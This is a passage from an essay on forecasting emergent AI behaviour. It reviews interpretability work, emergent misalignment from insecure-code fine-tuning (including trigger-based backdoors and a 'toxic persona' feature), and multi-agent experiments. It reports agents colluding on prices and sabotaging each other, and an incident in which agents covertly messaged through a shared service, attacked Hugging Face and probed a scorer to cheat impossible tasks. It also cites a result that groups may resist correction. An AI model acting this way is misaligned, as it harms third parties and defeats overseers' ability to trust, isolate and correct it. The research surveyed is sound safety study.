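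The best reply is the modular addition network, whose output depends almost entirely on ten internal quantities, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. This description is far shorter than a table of 12,769 sums, and it also applies to sums that were not in the training data. Experiments in which researchers removed parts of the network show that it relies on these quantities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's change during training as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The training data contained the answers but no trigonometry, so it would be misleading to say that the data programmed the method into the network.

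This reply shows that a trained network can meet the standard, but not that large language models generally do. The Dallas trace is some evidence that they sometimes do, since changing one internal variable, the state, changed the answer as expected. But Krakauer and colleagues can cite the prompts that nobody has explained, and they quote Anthropic's remark that faithful descriptions seem to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". The missing explanations are weak evidence in either direction, because a simple description may exist that current tools can't find.

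Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many different problems with a few compact ideas. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. High test scores alone could not prove it, because it depends on how a model reaches its answers.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Explaining behaviour that nobody was looking for is a harder test. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, and the model replied that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the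 effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the misalignment did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the misalignment, and someone who checked only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers discovered the effect by chance and were surprised by it. They also trained models to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a particular trigger. These models behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know it would have found nothing wrong.

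How often the effect occurs depends on the model, the training data and the questions. In Turner and colleagues' simplified version of the experiment, models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier often prevented it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code made behaviour worse in all four model families it tested, including the much larger Qwen3.5.

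*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the results changed with seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length and disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths.

### The "toxic persona" explanation

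Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. This OpenAI team first showed that the effect was not specific to code. Bad advice on health, law or car maintenance also produced it, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

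1. They described the model's internal activity with 2.1 million features.
2. They picked out the 1,000 that had become most active in the misaligned models.
3. They boosted each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour.
4. They examined the ten with the strongest effect, including the kinds of text that activated them.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Playing a bad character makes bad code or advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such material strengthens the character, which then affects other conversations.

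This explanation led to a useful warning sign. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data, while measured misalignment was still 0 percent. Misbehaviour appeared in the tests when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

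The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, though, and had questions that provoked it. In another analysis, they used only the fine-tuning data to compare the models. The toxic persona feature still ranked among the 100 features that had increased most, so someone checking those 100 might have noticed it. But the team did not test whether this approach could identify which features cause misbehaviour when nobody knows what misbehaviour to look for.

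Later work supports the explanation in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by boosting single features. It traced the features to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

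*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations based on internal features as subjective and argues that it is better to study how the fine-tuning data appears to the original model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagreed as of November 2026 about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

### The retreat from a complete account

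Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehave (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

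Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier, and Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its working models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey says the need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for people to check.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams changed direction for practical reasons, and neither decision proves that a complete account is impossible.

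Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of them were. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

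*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9 percent. It also notes that nobody outside the major AI companies knows whether interpretability techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures. Even if they do, a label for every neuron would be like a data sheet for every component, and a forecaster would still have to work out how the neurons act together on a prompt that nobody has tried.

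## Predicting groups of AI agents from single agents

Groups of AI agents are a favourable case for predicting a whole from its parts. Developers now often use language models as agents, which work towards a goal in steps by, for example, running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many agents may work together, and they may all be copies of one model. A forecaster who can't explain the model's behaviour from its internal parts can still measure it by putting a copy in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody could do with the people in Granovetter's square.

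### One operator or many owners

An agent in a company's team could usually do useful work alone, so the team passes Maier's test of operational independence. But the company chooses every agent's model and instructions and can stop them all, so the team fails his test of managerial independence and is close to a directed system. A market where shops' agents bargain with customers' agents passes both tests, and nobody in it can see every agent's instructions.

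A report on the risks of multi-agent AI systems, hosted by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), has a separate chapter on agents "under singular governance". Most experiments use agents governed this way because one research team runs them all, though researchers can imitate separate owners by giving agents conflicting goals.

### Agreement on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a group, and it earned nothing for wider agreement. The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter,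 within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Theorists had predicted this kind of agreement long before. In their simplest model of the naming game, players remember names and reuse the ones that worked. This model's results closely matched those of the language models, so predicting the agreement required knowing the interaction rule but hardly anything about language models.

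It was harder to predict which letter would win. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always chose A, and a single agent's first choice was also overwhelmingly A. With a ten-letter list that left out A, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues conclude that this collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents".

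A game with only two letters, Q and M, shows where the bias comes from. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. The bias appeared once the agent had a history. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, the agent chose M 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight likeliest histories, the agent's third choice was M 56.3 percent of the time. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just worked, so a small lead for M tends to grow until every agent uses it.

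These percentages describe one agent's responses, so a test of a single agent could have revealed the bias. The tester would have had to supply the histories that a group produces, much as hired actors could stage a riot to find a person's threshold for joining in. This is practical with two letters, because five remembered games have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion, so running the group is easier.

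Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. Earlier theory suggested that such a minority would need to make up 10 to 40 percent of the group to change its convention, and an experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents. Theory correctly predicted tipping points, as in Granovetter's crowds, but not how large the minority had to be to reach them.

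### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Agents in the naming game succeed by behaving alike, but in other tasks they have to differ. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents to each propose a whole number so that the total matched a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents that always make the same guess can produce only multiples of ten, so they would never reach a target of 374.

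Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The overall success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

Riedl then looked for synergy, information that the agents provide only in combination, using several measures, including the test by Rosas and colleagues. The pooled results showed synergy under all three prompts, but the evidence for individual groups was much weaker. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the Rosas test at the usual 5 percent significance level, and a well-calibrated test would pass about 5 percent by chance. An engineer therefore could not use the test to tell whether a particular group had synergy.

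The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents were instructed to think about one another, and even then three agents were no more informative than the best pair. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own. Groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions.

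These measures apply to a group that has already run. Riedl also found that, in 7,150 preliminary trials with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent, a simpler result that could help with forecasting. All of this comes from one game, and some models had problems of their own. Qwen3 agents, for example, could get stuck reasoning endlessly about the group's feedback.

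*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This test would give researchers a common standard, but it could exclude the agreed letter in the naming game, because any one agent's choice reveals it.

### Forecasting the best team structure

A developer usually wants to know whether a team will do better than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and a program combined their answers. The other three had a coordinator, debates between agents, or both. The researchers tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

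| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

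Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents. Teams did well in finance because several agents could study a company's filings, operations and news at the same time. In the planning game, one agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up computing budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

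Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 constants to the results. It uses the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score on the task, and measurements of coordination such as messages per turn. When tested on combinations left out of the fit, the formula explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, but it identified the best structure in 87 percent of cases. Choosing at random would be right in 20 percent of cases, and a formula that used only the model's ability was right in 54 percent.

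The left-out combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, and the formula predicted scores much less reliably on a kind of task that was not used to fit it. It did better with newer models on the web research tasks, where its average error for teams was 6.1 percentage points.

A much simpler formula, using only ability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36 percent of the variation in scores. The coordination measurements therefore added little to the score forecasts, although some information of this kind is needed to rank different structures with the same number of agents. Kim and colleagues obtained these measurements by running the teams, so a designer with a new structure would have to build and run it before using the full formula.

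A single agent's score also seems to help predict whether a team is worthwhile. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. On the office tasks, however, agents that debated did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. The statistical term for this threshold was also no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

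### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. They found that the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for ten, and warned that larger groups might face fundamental barriers. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. Beyond that, the overhead of a larger team outweighed its gains in efficiency.

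*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team at Anthropic. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days. The new team generated a third as much text, and its proof was a seventh as long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because Anthropic also used a different model and gave the new team 47 results that the earlier one had proved.

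This success is compatible with the losses that Kim and colleagues measured. A long proof divides into many statements, and a computer can check each one as soon as an agent finishes it. The 1,000 agents also did not have to share a budget meant for one. How large a useful team can be therefore depends on the task as well as the agents.

How the agents coordinated also mattered. Martin reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs. The 1,000 agents had no such platform, but used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out. This limit was easier to foresee, because an engineer can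 estimate the total demand by adding up what each agent uses, much as a designer adds up weights.

### When good agents make a bad group

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one failure that repeated tests of a single agent would probably have revealed. Thirty agents started building a game together, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate copies of the code. If a tester had started one agent 30 times, the same name would presumably have kept appearing. But the tester might not have considered the repetition a fault, because it does no harm when an agent works alone.

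In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts favoured the right option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For most models, groups with the same facts between them were right in only 17 to 36 percent of 400 runs, worse than chance. Groups running the newer Mythos 5 model reached about 85 percent. Testing one agent's judgement would not have shown that the group would fail to share and use what its members knew.

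Anthropic also simulated a market in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An owner who saw only that their agent sought profit would not have known that the sellers would stop competing.

The test that most closely imitated agents with separate owners used three copies of the same model, none of which knew about the others. Each was told to translate the same program into a different programming language. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work. Anyone who had read all three sets of instructions could have predicted a conflict, but separate owners would each have seen only their own. How the conflict ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in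 98 percent of 120 runs, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or did not settle.

### The agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but they installed software through the same internal service, whose design did not keep users' activity separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the service as a hidden channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

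Many of these agents had unintentionally impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The account may be wrong in some details, because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents and their data lacked a small fraction of the messages.

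Tests of single agents could have revealed part of this, such as whether an agent given an impossible task would try to cheat. But no test on an isolated machine would have shown that the agents could reach one another, because that depended on the shared service. Engineers could have discovered it by inspecting the service, without running any agents.

A single agent's response to the others was also testable, at least in part. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes one agent's reasoning that it should continue because "peers doing it". That resembles a threshold in Granovetter's model, and a tester could look for it by showing one agent invented messages from others. But it is unclear how much the messages changed the agents. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find them unless it was already exploring ways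 to cheat.

Anderson argues that even if a single-agent test produced the worrying behaviour, it could not show how a swarm would develop or what it could do. The messages from one stage affected what agents did at the next, so a tester would have had to invent a history of messages that only the group could produce. Individually safe agents can also form an unsafe group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group may not accept correction even if each of its agents does.

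In 2025 Hammond and colleagues warned in general terms that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member had. This gave developers a reason to test groups, but according to Anderson, the reports that AI companies publish with new models still included very few such tests in August 2026.

### Which facts predicted the group

| Group property | Did anyone predict it, or could they have? | Facts needed |
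|---|---|---|
| Agents agree on one letter | Yes, from earlier theory | The interaction rule |
| Which letter they choose | Sometimes | One agent's first choices if it has a strong preference; otherwise its responses to the histories a group produces |
| How many committed agents can change the letter | Theory predicted a tipping point but often not its size | Trials with whole groups |
| Which team structure works best | Yes, in 87 percent of left-out cases on familiar kinds of task | The single agent's score, the task and measurements from earlier teams |
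| Many agents choose the same name for their code | Probably, though nobody reports doing so | Repeated runs of one agent |
| Agents overlook facts that only one of them knows | Not from one agent's judgement | Trials with whole groups |
| OpenAI's agents communicate and join an attack | Researchers foresaw the general danger but not this event | The shared service, the impossible tasks and the agents' responses to one another's messages |

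The successful forecasts relied on access that is easiest to get when one operator runs everything. That operator can copy any agent, read its instructions and test the whole group in advance. In a true system of systems, no owner has this access to the others' agents. A shop could still test its own agent against simulated rivals, but the results would be useful only while the real rivals behaved like the simulated ones.
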